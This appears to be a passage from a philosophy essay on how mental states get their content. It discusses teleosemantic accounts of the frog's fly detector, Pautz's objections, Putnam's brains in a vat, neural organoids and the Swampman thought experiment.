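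Dretske raised the problem using the example of marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north and so steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the function of the internal magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent in this case. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they represent it correctly, even though the bacteria die.

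Giving the bacteria a second sense would not settle what their state represents. If they also steered by dim light, one could say that it represents "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske answered that an animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of nearby causes for its state to represent. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and it doesn't help with the frog, whose detector is innate. Yet it is hard to explain perception without contents about distant objects. People who see a chair across the room walk over and sit on it, which would make no sense if they had seen only a pattern of light.

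### What the frog needed, what it responds to and what explains its success

Millikan holds that the frog's signal represents food, because food is what the tongue mechanism needed in the past. Neither light nor a retinal image feeds a frog, so the distality problem hardly arises. The content is also food rather than small dark moving things, since the tongue mechanism's success doesn't depend on which visible features revealed the prey.

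However, frogs need more than food to flourish. They also need the fly to be uninfected and no hungry crow to be nearby. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase produced descendants only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched. If a state represents everything that its consumer needed, a male that chases a healthy female shortly before a bat eats her has misrepresented her. Millikan replies that the producer must also be able to detect the condition, and nothing in the light shows whether a fly is infected. But Martínez argues that producers can detect such conditions in the relevant sense. This is plausible if detecting a condition only means responding to a cue that makes it more probable, since a cue that makes food more probable usually makes uninfected food more probable too.

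Paul Pietroski objects that Millikan's theory can assign contents that have little to do with what an animal perceives. He imagines creatures called kimu that acquire, through a mutation, a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valley. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps the kimu avoid snorfs. On Millikan's theory the state therefore represents something like "fewer snorfs this way", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly join a crowd of them carrying a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that a tortoise can represent food even though it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

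For Neander, content depends instead on what the producer was selected to respond to. The kimu's state then represents red, and the frog's firing represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye isn't sensitive to nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. A frog that snaps at a pellet is not in error, and Neander thinks this is right, since every part of the frog is working as it should. Error is still possible, because frogs with a certain kind of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own limbs, which are neither small nor fly-like.

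The distality problem is harder for Neander, because the frog's eye responds to light as well as to moving things. She adds the condition that a state represents the farther of two causes if selection favoured responding to the nearer one as a means of responding to the farther one, and not the other way round. The frog responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to small dark moving things, so the firing represents those things. Responding to them was in turn a means of getting food, but Neander can answer that the firing doesn't represent food, because the eye is causally sensitive to the moving thing and not to its food value. Some critics doubt that the added condition fits her basic idea, and Peter Schulte argues that it gives the wrong contents in certain cases, perhaps including smell.

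Shea starts from what the whole animal achieves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, the animal must produce the outcome robustly, from various inputs and in various conditions, and a process such as selection or learning must have stabilised it. Frogs catch flies from many positions, and can do so because earlier catches fed their ancestors. Shea then asks which correlation explains this success most directly. The firing's correlation with a retinal pattern explains a catch only because the pattern correlates with a fly, so the firing's correlation with a fly at that spot is the more direct explanation.

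He also suggests imagining each correlation strengthened in turn as a rough check. If the firing correlated more strongly with flies, the frog would catch more of them. If it correlated more strongly with a retinal pattern that pellets also produce, the frog would gain much less. A rainforest frog finds pools to spawn in by the look and smell of the pitcher plants that hold them. By the same reasoning, its state represents water and not pitcher plants, because spawning in a pool without a plant would be a complete success.

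Shea deals with the crow by observing that causal explanations do not normally list everything that could have gone wrong but didn't. But he doesn't settle on a single content for the frog's representation, because "fly", in the zoologist's sense, and "flying nutritious thing" explain the frog's success about equally well.

Millikan says the frog represents food, Neander says a small dark moving thing, and Shea says a fly or something close to it. All of these are outside the frog. Buckner instead looks to the future, holding that a state represents whatever a learner tends to track better over time as it corrects its failed predictions. For example, a bird that pecks at a wax fly, finds that it doesn't taste as expected and becomes choosier is getting better at tracking prey rather than specks. An animal that never noticed or learned from its mistakes would have no content of this kind,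 but Buckner allows that simpler animals have simpler kinds of content.

### Pautz on the content of experience

We may not mind if there is no exact answer about what a frog's neural firing represents, but it is harder to accept that there is no answer about what colour someone is seeing. Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, uses this point against theories like Dretske's and Tye's, on which being conscious of a property consists in tracking it with a state that can affect one's beliefs.

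He imagines a planet on which every object has a smaller object inside it. The inner object is red if the outer one is black, reddish-orange if it is grey, and green if it is white. A very fast chemical process links the two colours, so changing either would change the other. When Mary, who lives there, looks at a black rock, her brain state depends equally on the black outside and the red inside. Is her experience of black or of red?

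If the physical facts don't settle which colour Mary experiences, a tracking theorist seems forced to say that it is indeterminate. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, calls such indeterminacy incoherent. The alternative is to find a special relation, which he labels tracking-17, that Mary has to the black she sees but not to red, which she has never seen. But she will also have another relation, tracking-18, to red but not to black, and it may differ from tracking-17 only by one extra causal step. If being conscious of a colour is tracking-17, Mary's relation to black is almost the same as her relation to red, which Pautz finds absurd. He adds that seeing black, grey and white gives Mary a reason to believe that black is more like grey than like white. If tracking-18 gives similar reasons, she also has reason to believe that red is more like orange than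 like green, although she has never seen these colours. If it doesn't, a tiny difference between the two relations determines whether she has such reasons.

The 2021 paper adds a case in which history supports two different contents for the same state. A brain state has the function of tracking blue in one species and yellow in another. A father from the first species and a mother from the second have a child, Karl, who has a visual cortex but no eyes. One day Karl is in this state and hallucinates a colour, which would be blue given his father's ancestry but yellow given his mother's.

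A tracking theorist can reply to the case of the rocks by asking how colour vision helped Mary's ancestors. If it helped them tell slippery surfaces from rough ones, the outer colours explain their success. Pautz doubts that functions will help here, but he grants for the sake of argument that something picks out the black. His main objection is that nearly identical relations can't differ so much in importance. This is doubtful as a general principle, since a banknote and a perfect forgery may differ only in who printed them, yet only one is money. Pautz could answer that money depends on convention and seeing black does not. His objection largely stands for experience.

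Pautz's argument has less force against a theory that is only about content. It depends on the assumption, which Dretske and Tye accept, that what an experience is like depends on what it represents. Neander and Papineau deny that consciousness and content are necessarily connected, so they can allow that the content of Mary's visual state is somewhat indefinite without concluding that her experience is too. Pautz accepts indeterminacy where there is no experience. An insentient robot might track a surface's tendency to reflect photons, or its more abstract tendency to reflect anything that behaves as light does, and he thinks there is no fact about which the robot represents.

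### How definite content has to be

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand a unique content. Coelho Mollo and Millière call metaphysical worries about determinacy misguided if theories of content are understood as scientific explanations. Shea's reason is that we have no trustworthy intuitions about what a cell in a frog's retina represents. We attribute content to it to explain behaviour, and if two contents explain the behaviour equally well, there may be nothing more to find out. A simple mechanism can't be expected to distinguish flying insects from flying food.

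Bergman compares this indeterminacy with vagueness, which does not make words such as "bald" meaningless. He argues that the indeterminacy is real. Philosophers have discussed the frog for decades without agreeing even on which answer a good theory should give, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. But they may disagree because they are asking different questions. Neander wants to explain how a frog detects its prey, while Millikan and Shea want to explain why snapping benefits the frog, and each question may have a definite answer. Bergman does not expect the indeterminacy to spread to human beliefs, because we use beliefs to make inferences. Someone who believes there is a fly on the table will draw different conclusions than someone who believes there is food on it.

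If these philosophers are right, a theory still has to exclude most candidates, and those that remain should explain the same successes and agree about most errors. "Fly" and "flying food" pass because a pellet is neither, so both contents make a response to it an error. In a system with several parts, the contents must also fit together. Shea discusses a brain circuit that judges the colour of a display of dots when colour determines the reward. One state may represent that most of the dots are red, and another that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots. Alternatively, the first may represent that the display is mostly red, and the second that the reward depends on the overall colour. Either pair explains the choice, but taking one content from each pair doesn't.

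Indeterminacy about whether a frog's visual state represents a fly or a pattern on its retina would be much more serious than harmless vagueness. When something deceives the eye, the pattern can occur without a fly, and a state that might represent only the pattern might not be about the frog's surroundings at all. A parallel doubt about language models, that their states might represent only patterns in text, can't be dismissed as harmless either.

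### A test for rival contents

To find out what a state represents, one can list the rival candidates for its content, look for cases where they differ on whether the state is correct, and ask which candidate best explains why selection or learning kept the state. The table shows the first two steps for the frog. Each entry gives whether a firing would be correct in that case if it had the content at the top of the column.

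| What happens | Retinal pattern | Small dark moving thing | Fly | Frog food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pellet flies past | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| A poisonous fly passes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| An edible flying beetle passes | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| A device projects a moving spot straight onto the retina | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| An electrode sets off the cell | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

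The detector's content has to be determined from its evolutionary history, because the frog may snap in all of these cases, which would show only what makes the detector fire. Projected spots never fed a frog, so the retinal pattern explains the detector's survival only through its link with prey. If the frog's ancestors ate beetles as well as flies, those meals also helped preserve the detector, which supports food rather than flies as its content. If they ate only flies, the history may not distinguish between the two, and on Shea's view one should then accept both. Neander would say the detector represents a small dark moving thing, because she wants the history to explain what the eye responds to. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to say what the history is supposed to explain.

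## What a brain in a vat represents

If an electrode sets off the frog's detector, the firing is a mistake, because the detector got its function by helping ancestral frogs eat, and responding to electrodes never did that. All the input to a brain in a vat comes from something like an electrode. By the same reasoning, its states should still be about apples and trees, and nearly always wrong. Hilary Putnam concluded instead that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think about trees at all. Whether the two conclusions conflict depends on where the brain came from.

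### Putnam's argument

*Brains in a vat* (Putnam, 1981) begins with an ant crawling across sand, leaving a track that happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not mean to draw anything, so the track is not a picture of him. The track would not refer to him even if it happened to spell out his name. Adding an intention to depict Churchill would not fully explain how a mark can represent him, because the ant would already have to be able to think about Churchill to have that intention, and it is just as hard to explain how a thought can be about him.

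Putnam argues that a mental image, like marks in sand, does not represent something just by resembling it. In his example, people on a planet without trees find a sheet of paper dropped by a passing spaceship. Paint spilled on it happens to look exactly like a painting of a tree. One person later forms a mental image of it that matches an Earth person's image of a tree in every detail, but the image does not represent a tree. A feeling of understanding would not be enough either. A hypnotized man might run through Japanese sentences about trees in his head and feel that he understood them, although he could not say what they meant. Putnam calls a theory of reference "magical" if, according to it, words or images have a built-in connection with their objects, regardless of what caused them and what their users are disposed to do with them.

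His argument about vats then goes roughly as follows:

1. No word, image or thought refers to anything by its own nature.
2. Nobody can refer to things such as trees or vats without causal contact with them, or with things in terms of which one could describe them.
3. Brains that have always been in vats have no such contact with vats.
4. So their word "vat" does not refer to vats.
5. So when they think "we are brains in a vat", they are not thinking that they are brains in a vat.

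Putnam concludes that the hypothesis refutes itself. If we were such brains, our sentence "we are brains in a vat" would mean at most that we were brains in a vat within the scenes the machinery presents to us. In those scenes we have ordinary bodies, so the sentence would be false. If we are not such brains, the sentence is also false.

Putnam defends the third premise against the objection that these brains are connected to a vat because they need it to stay alive and think. He replies that this connection lies behind every word they use, "tree" as much as "vat", so it can't make "vat" in particular refer to vats.

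The final step is more doubtful, because it depends on what the brains' words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* discusses Donald Davidson's suggestion that their sentences are true when the computer is in the right electronic state. If so, "we are brains in a vat" could be true, since the computer might be in that state. Crispin Wright avoids the problem with a version that requires only that the brains' words mean something different from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains some critics' objection that a person who doubts whether she is in a vat can't assume that her word "vat" refers to vats. This matters for refuting a sceptic, but a theory of content mainly needs the fourth step, which does not depend on it.

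### The machine at the typewriter

To support that step, Putnam adapts a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its typed conversation from a human being's. Putnam's "Turing Test for Reference" is meant to establish whether a conversation partner uses words to refer to the same things as we do. He imagines a machine that passes, although its only connection with the outside is an electric typewriter and its program makes no provision for eyes, ears or limbs. It types beautifully about the scenery of New England, but it could not recognise an apple or a steeple in front of it.

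People connect their talk of apples to what they see and do. "Language entry rules" take them from an experience of an apple to the words "I see an apple", and "language exit rules" take them from the words "I am going to buy some apples" to the shop. Putnam's machine has neither kind of rule and only turns sentences into other sentences. Two such machines could keep conversing if the rest of the world disappeared. He argues that rules connecting words only with words do not determine what any of the words refer to. Readers take the machine's output to be about apples because by their own convention "apple" refers to apples, much as they see a picture of Churchill in the sand.

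The machine is still causally linked to apples, since its programmers had seen apples and would presumably have written a different program in a world without them. Putnam considers this link too weak, partly because it is conceivable, though fantastically unlikely, that the same machine could have existed without any apples. He gives more weight to the fact that the machine would type the same sentences if all apples vanished.

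On its own, that reason would exclude too much. Putnam himself says that people can refer to Churchill, although Churchill is dead and their use of his name doesn't depend on his continuing to exist. Nor does reference require the ability to recognise a thing. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech, but he holds that his word "elm" refers to elms because he defers to people who can. He can, however, take a leaf to an expert or read the label on a tree, whereas the machine can't interact with anything in this way. His case against the machine therefore rests on its complete lack of entry and exit rules. He assumes, but does not really show, that a causal chain through other speakers could not make up for this lack.

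Putnam's vat brains are better equipped than the machine. They have nerve endings for input and output and work by the same rules as other brains, so he thinks it would be absurd to deny that they are conscious and intelligent. They also have entry and exit rules, which connect their words with incoming and outgoing nerve signals. But in his view the incoming signals do not represent trees, any more than the spilled paint does, so connecting a word with them does not connect it with trees.

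A tracking theorist can disagree here, because a pattern of activity in a visual system, unlike a pattern of paint, may have a function. If it does, how the visual system came about matters.

### Four brains with different pasts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a brain in a scientist's laboratory might pick up words from the scientist, who has seen trees. To rule this out, Putnam imagines that every sentient being is in a vat and that the automatic machinery looking after them arose by cosmic chance or has always existed. His is one of at least four cases called "brain in a vat".

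- An adult whom surgeons envatted last week has spent decades among trees and apples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, content externalists would say that her thoughts keep their old contents for a while. When she thinks that she has hands, she is thinking about hands, and she is wrong.
- A human brain that went into a vat at birth has human ancestors but has never had any contact with apples of its own. A computer stimulates it, and the programmer, who has seen apples, designed the program to imitate them.
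- Putnam's vat brains have no programmer, and nobody has ever lived outside the vats. They do communicate, since the machinery passes what one of them "says" to the others. Putnam doesn't explain how the brains themselves arose, but they can't have inherited anything from ancestors who saw trees.
- The accidental vat brain comes from Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. It arose by chance, has been alone in its vat all its life, and is an exact duplicate of the brain of someone who is looking at a tomato.

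In *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, Kriegel (2013) imagines that a brain exactly like his own was put in a vat at the moment he was born. Whenever the machine attached to it is in state S1, the brain has an experience just like the one Kriegel has when he sees an apple. The machine's states S2 and S3 do the same for bananas and cherries. For each of the four cases, the table shows what the brain state produced by S1 represents according to each theory. "Apple" in the table covers both an apple and something that merely looks like one.

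| Theory | Adult envatted last week | Human brain envatted at birth, with a programmed computer | Putnam's vat brains | Accidental vat brain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske 1981, information alone | S1 | S1 | S1 | S1, if its input is regular enough | Only what the state now guarantees matters |
| Dretske 1988, learned states | Apple | S1, if the computer responds to the brain's output | S1, on the same condition | Nothing, unless it learns | The content is what the state indicated while learning gave it a use |
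| Dretske 1995, indicator functions | Apple | Red and round, by inheritance; S1, by learning | S1, by learning | Nothing, unless it learns | Evolution and learning can each supply a function |
| Millikan | Apple | Something like food within reach, by inheritance; S1, by learning | S1, by learning | Nothing, unless it learns | The content is the condition that explains the consumer's past successes |
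| Tye 1995 and 2000 | Apple | Apple, if optimal conditions include a human body | Unsettled | Unsettled | The state's past causes don't matter, but something must fix which conditions are optimal |
| Fodor | Unclear | S1, or the nerve signals it produces | S1, or the nerve signals | S1 or nerve signals, if it has regular input | Other causes must depend on the one that fixes the content |

Fodor's theory is hard to apply to the adult. Apples and S1 act on her brain through the same nerve signals. As with the frog's flies and pellets, neither effect therefore seems to depend on the other in the one-sided way he requires.

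The entries about learning assume that the vat brain can affect what happens to it. Suppose the brain sends out signals that would move an arm, and the computer responds with signals for a sweet taste if and only if the computer is in S1. In time, the brain learns to send the arm signals whenever it is in the brain state that S1 produces. That brain state came to control an output because it indicated S1, so on Dretske's 1988 theory it acquires the function of indicating S1. The theory requires only an output that learning can connect with the state, so the output doesn't have to move a muscle.

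Kriegel's own machine instead stimulates the brain at random and merely happens to match the course of a normal life. In this brain too, sweetness may follow reaching signals and strengthen them, but it follows them only by coincidence. S1 did not make sweetness any more likely to follow reaching, so the fact that the state indicates S1 does not explain why the connection formed. On Dretske's 1988 theory, such a brain would have learned nothing that gives its states content, even though a responsive computer could have given it exactly the same sequence of inputs.

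### A missing history or a missing body

The adult and the accidental brain could be physically identical and float in identical vats. On the theories of Dretske (1988 and 1995) and Millikan, the adult's state represents an apple and the accidental brain's state represents nothing, so the vat can't be what deprives the accidental brain of content. A body wouldn't give it content either, since these theories also deny content to Swampman, at least until he learns something. Pautz likewise says the accidental brain has no evolutionary history, so none of its states has the function of tracking any shape. He adds that the historical theory Tye later adopted has the same implication.

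This reason applies to most teleosemantic theories. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) reports that the overwhelming majority of teleosemantics' defenders, including Millikan, Dretske, Papineau, Neander, Shea and Garson, base functions on history. On their theories, what, if anything, a brain in a vat represents therefore depends on whether it has a suitable past.

The human brain envatted at birth has no history of its own with apples, but its genes come from people whose visual systems helped them find fruit and avoid cliffs. A heart grown from human cells in a dish would plausibly have the function of pumping blood, even if no blood ever entered it. Likewise, a frog that hatched in a laboratory and only ever encountered pellets would still have a detector with the same function as its ancestors' detectors. If human visual states have an inherited function of indicating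 colours and shapes, those of a human brain in a vat should have it too, and they misrepresent whenever S1 triggers them.

However, inheritance can supply only some contents. Nobody is born able to classify things as apples, and on Dretske's 1995 theory this ability comes from learning. The envatted brain learns about the computer, so its state could have two functions, an inherited one of indicating something red and round and an acquired one of indicating S1. The brain would then be wrong about what is in front of it but right about S1. This is odd, but a theory that lets evolution fix the content of experience and learning fix the content of thought seems to allow it.

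The verdict on the adult may also depend on how long she stays in the vat. Suppose she stays for forty years and learns to manage whatever the computer presents to her. Her states were useful in connection with apples before she entered the vat, and have since been useful in connection with S1. Theorists who hold that only recent selection fixes a function, as some do about penguins' flippers, might say that her states have come to represent S1. If so, she would gradually stop being mistaken without ever discovering her error.

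### Content about the computer

Since Putnam, many philosophers have held that a lifelong vat brain represents the states of the computer that cause its experiences. As Kriegel describes the reasoning, the brain's apple-like experience represents a computer state, S1, because S1 is the external condition that regularly accompanies it. Such a claim can be true or false in the ordinary way. Someone who studied the wiring and said that the experience represents S27 would be mistaken.

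But S1 is only one link in a causal chain. Putnam mentions three things that "tree" might refer to in his vat brains' language: trees "in the image", the electronic impulses that cause experiences of trees, and the features of the program responsible for those impulses. He doesn't choose between them. This is the distality problem again, with a computer in place of the pond. Information alone can't solve it, because the brain state carries information about both the impulses and S1. Learning gives a better answer if the computer responds to the brain. Reaching then succeeds because the computer is in S1 and S1 determines what it does next, while the impulses matter only as a sign of S1. Shea's test selects the correlation that most directly explains success, so it favours S1.

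It also makes error possible. If a fault in the computer occasionally produces the same impulses in state S27, and reaching then brings no sweetness, the brain wrongly represents that the computer is in S1. Dretske's theory of information does not, on its own, allow for this error or the frog's.

Such errors would be rare, though, which is the view's most surprising consequence. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau (2023) discusses a vat brain that has an experience as of a yellow ball. If the experience is about the brain's actual environment, it is usually accurate, because the computer's registers are usually in their "yellow ball" state when it occurs. The brain is even right when it thinks it is not in a vat, since the computer has not assigned it to anything that counts as a "vat" in the brain's language.

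Angela Mendelovici objects that this brain is clearly mistaken about something. She takes this to show that experience has a more basic kind of content, which comes from what it is like for the subject and doesn't depend on the environment. Papineau shares her sense that the brain is mistaken but doubts her explanation, because he can't see what it would be for the world to match an experience in this more basic way. He argues that the world can't match an experience by resembling it, since an experience and an external object are too different in kind. If the experience instead represents a power to cause experiences of that type, it is accurate, because the computer has that power. He says existing theories of representation offer other ways to explain the mistake, though he does not set one out here.

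Inherited functions would explain why a human brain envatted at birth is wrong about its surroundings, without appeal to a special kind of content. They can't explain why an accidental vat brain would be wrong, though many people will feel that it is just as badly deceived. A historical theorist has to say that this feeling is misleading, because the accidental brain represents nothing and so is not deceived.

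The programmer might also make a difference. Someone who has only seen photographs of okapis can think about okapis, because the photographs came from them. If a programmer modelled S1 on real apples, perhaps a brain that S1 stimulates can think about apples in the same way. Putnam seems to doubt this. He says that if the treeless planet had received a real painting of a tree, its inhabitants' mental images would still not have represented a tree for them. Yet he admits that someone might disagree because a causal chain leads back to trees, and he replaces the painting with spilled paint to remove that chain. Since his vats have no programmer and Kriegel's machine runs at random, neither example settles whether a carefully programmed computer could enable a brain to think about real things such as apples.

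### Whether the familiar theories can give it an apple

Kriegel thinks the envatted brain's experience also represents an apple in a sense, because an apple is what the experience presents to the brain. He finds that none of the familiar theories, as it stands, gives the experience this content, though he doesn't claim that no theory of the kind could. His verdict is right about some of these theories but too hasty about others.

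Kriegel is right about Dretske's theory of information, which requires that the state occur only when there is an apple. In the vat, it occurs when there isn't one. He is right about Dretske's theory of learned states too, since nothing in the brain's life ever indicated apples. He is also right about the version of Fodor's theory he uses, which requires that apples have actually caused the state at some time. A version without this requirement would not obviously do better, because S1's effect on the brain does not seem to depend on the effect of apples.

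Kriegel overstates what Millikan's theory requires. On his version, a state represents apples only if it occurred mostly when apples were present, but she allows for signals that are usually false. Kriegel also objects that a brain in a vat faces no selection pressures, and that if it reproduces at all, its success doesn't depend on apples. But a function depends on the selection that produced the mechanism, and for a human brain that selection happened long before anyone put it in a vat. A man who will never have children faces no selection pressure, yet his heart still has the function of pumping blood. Kriegel's objection does work for a brain without ancestors, though he describes only a brain exactly like his own that went into a vat when he was born, and doesn't say where it came from.

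Tye's theory, which Kriegel does not discuss, escapes Kriegel's objection to simple causal theories. Tye's definition depends on what would happen in optimal conditions, whether or not they ever occur. Apples would cause the envatted brain's experiences if someone connected the brain to a human body in good light, although Kriegel says that apples never cause them "under any conditions".

It is hard to say why those conditions are the optimal ones. As Pautz points out, one could also connect the accidental brain to sense organs and limbs so that square things caused the state it shares with someone looking at a round tomato, and that state caused behaviour suited to square things. Nothing about the accidental brain makes one set of connections more correct than the other. For a brain with human genes, there is a reason to prefer the usual connections, because human brains evolved with them.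 A defender of Tye can use this reason to give the human brain apple-like content, but only by relying on history.

Whether this counts as representing an apple depends on whether the experience must represent that kind of fruit or only its appearance. Apples have a particular biology, and a fruit from another planet could look the same without it. Kriegel concedes that the envatted brain's experience represents something that looks like an apple, or is "apple-y", and he says the same of his own experiences. This concession helps his opponents, because they only have to explain how a brain that has never encountered an apple could represent something with a certain colour and shape. Inherited functions are best suited to contents like these. Dretske's 1995 theory can therefore plausibly attribute most of the content Kriegel wants to a human brain, but it attributes none of it to the accidental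 brain.

### Neural organoids

Laboratories already grow human brain tissue that has never been part of a body. Neural organoids are small structures grown from stem cells that reproduce some features of a developing brain. Some produce complex electrical rhythms like those in the brains of premature babies, but most have no sensory input or motor output. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) argues that such organoids are unlikely to be conscious, partly because they are unlikely to represent anything.

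An organoid is a purer test than a brain in a vat. No computer feeds it structured signals, so its states can't be about a computer, and it can't learn from the results of what it does. If its activity has any content, that content would almost have to come from its human ancestry.

Croxford and Bayne observe that an organoid has only very coarse relations with its surroundings, so content externalism seems to leave its states without content. This follows only if content can't depend on the relations that the organoid's ancestors had to things. Croxford and Bayne rely more on the argument that nothing is a representation unless some system treats it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't an instance of the word unless someone or something reads it that way. Similarly, activity in an organoid represents nothing unless another part of the tissue can use it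 as a representation, and they think it very unlikely that any part can.

Croxford and Bayne also consider whether content might be inherited. In an ordinary brain, one strip of cortex contains a map of the body, and activity at a given point on the map represents a touch on, say, the hand. If an organoid grew the same map, activity at that point might also represent a touch on the hand, and it would be a misrepresentation because the organoid has no hand. They reply that a 3D-printed model of the map would have the same structure but would represent nothing unless something used it.

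The comparison is not quite fair, because a printed model has the map's shape but not its ancestry, on which the proposal depends. The heart grown in a dish is a closer parallel. A historical theory also doesn't require that anything be able to use the map now. A consumer may still have a function it can't perform, as the damaged pineal gland does. But Millikan's theory does require that there be a consumer, with a function of its own, for which the map's activity was meant.

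Croxford and Bayne's doubts about development therefore carry more weight. Genes lay down only a rough version of the body map, which needs activity from a real body to mature. Without that activity, they expect the normal pruning of connections to disrupt the map. They cite people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting trouble seeing shape and fine detail if surgeons remove the cataracts only after the age of ten. Organoids that grow without guidance also vary widely, with cell types in random places and some regions duplicated or missing. In such tissue, it may be impossible to identify one part that makes representations and another that evolved to use them. Kriegel's imagined brain in a vat does not have this problem, because its machine gives it the same stimulation that shaped his own brain.

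*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss organoid consciousness on grounds such as the lack of a body. Showing that organoids are not conscious wouldn't settle whether their activity has content. The inherited-function view could still apply to tissue more mature than today's. If an organoid grew a proper body map and the regions that evolved to use it, the view would imply that some of the organoid's activity represented touches on a hand that never existed.

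## Whether content requires a history

Most historical theories imply that the accidental vat brain represents nothing, although it may be physically identical to a brain that has thoughts. Critics see this as a reason to reject the theories, but they usually argue from Swampman because he has a working body in ordinary surroundings and lacks only a history.

### The argument from Swampman

In Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

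Critics of historical theories argue as follows:

1. Swampman has thoughts with content, just as Davidson did.
2. Swampman has no history of selection, whether by evolution or by learning.
3. So content does not require a history of selection.

The second premise is true by stipulation, so the argument depends on the first, which the philosophers who introduced such duplicates rejected. Davidson wrote that his replica couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that he didn't see how it could mean anything by its sounds. Millikan recalls in *On Swampkinds* that in 1984 she imagined a similar accidental double and denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. Davidson was concerned that the double lacked a personal past, while Millikan was more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary one.

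Many others find the first premise obvious. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers who want a scientific account of the mind. The main reason they gave for not accepting teleosemantics was Swampman. *The Swampman Puzzle and Diachronic Holism* also takes a scientific outlook and argues that Swampman has a genuine mind.

The argument needs only the premise that Swampman has some thoughts with content, perhaps the thought that there is something red in front of him. Most externalists would reject the stronger premise that he has all of Davidson's thoughts. They would deny, for example, that he can think about Davidson's mother, since he has never had any contact with her.

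### Dretske's car

Dretske replied with an analogy, which *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes. A whirlwind happens to assemble a car that is molecule-for-molecule identical to Dretske's own Toyota Tercel. Dretske holds that the new car's gas gauge does not represent the fuel level, because it does not have the function of indicating it. If the pointer in Dretske's own car sticks at "full", the gauge is faulty and misrepresents the fuel level. On his view, a stuck pointer in the new car is neither a fault nor a misrepresentation, because the pointer was never there for any purpose.

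Dretske similarly says that nothing in a gauge's intrinsic properties shows whether it is an altimeter, a pressure gauge, a very bad speedometer or a fancy paperweight. He adds that a label may help, but that brains don't have labels.

The analogy undermines one reason for accepting the first premise, the principle that exact duplicates must represent the same things. But it doesn't show that brains are like gauges. A gauge gets its function from people, so nobody expects a gauge to have a function if people neither made it nor used it. Someone who thinks that minds have original intentionality will say that brains differ from gauges in this respect.

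Dretske also allows that an object's normal use may settle its function. If a passer-by drove the whirlwind's car and relied on its gauge, the gauge would presumably soon have the function of indicating fuel. Swampman relies on his own inner states from his first minute. On Dretske's theory of learned states, they acquire functions only once learning has connected them to behaviour because of what they indicate, but that need not take long.

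Some philosophers accept that Swampman would acquire content only after a delay. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea agrees that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that Swampman's states come to have content, but still requires content to depend on structures that persist for a reason that gives them functions. Allowing content to arise later makes the historical view easier to accept, though it is still odd that Swampman could begin to have thoughts without behaving any differently.

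Papineau has a bolder reply, which *Teleosemantics and Swampman* endorses. He treats teleosemantics as a discovery about what representation is, like the discovery that water is H2O. An intuition that XYZ is water would be no reason to revise chemistry, so, on this view, the intuition that Swampman thinks is no reason to revise teleosemantics. But XYZ differs from water in its present composition, while Swampman differs from Davidson only in his past. Swampman's present structure seems to explain his behavior as well as Davidson's structure explained Davidson's. A historical theorist therefore has to show that history matters to something that present structure does not determine.

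### Millikan on real kinds

Millikan first asks whether the dispute is only about words. William James told a story about campers who went round a tree to get a better view of a squirrel, which kept moving so that it always faced them from the other side of the trunk. Whether they went round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means, since they had been north, east, south and west of it but never behind it. "Thinking" might be ambiguous in the same way. When a man thinks of his wife, evolution has shaped his brain, he has learned about her by dealing with her, his brain is wired in a certain way, and he is disposed to respond to her in certain ways. Swampman has the wiring, and perhaps the dispositions, but no history of evolution or learning. Unless something of substance depends on it, we could simply decide whether to call what he does "thinking".

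Millikan argues that humans and Swampman do not belong to the same real kind. A real kind, in her sense, is a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few of them reveals a lot about the rest. Samples of gold are alike because of their inner constitution, and bullfrogs are alike because their genes are copies from a shared pool and selection keeps removing harmful mutations.

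Davidson belongs to two different sorts of kind, one with Swampman and one with other humans. He and Swampman have the same inner structure, so one could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent and can play the piano. He and the reader are both human, so one could learn from the reader that Davidson probably has a salivation reflex, but not which languages he speaks. It doesn't follow that Swampman and the reader belong to a common kind. One can infer that Swampman probably salivates, since he is like Davidson and Davidson is like other humans. But Millikan says this inference only combines two separate facts, because whatever makes humans alike has no connection with Swampman.

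Millikan adds that swamp people don't form a kind, because chance could also produce something one molecule different from Swampman, then something two molecules different, and so on up to a starfish or the Eiffel Tower. She also argues that none of Swampman's organs work properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore doesn't think at all.

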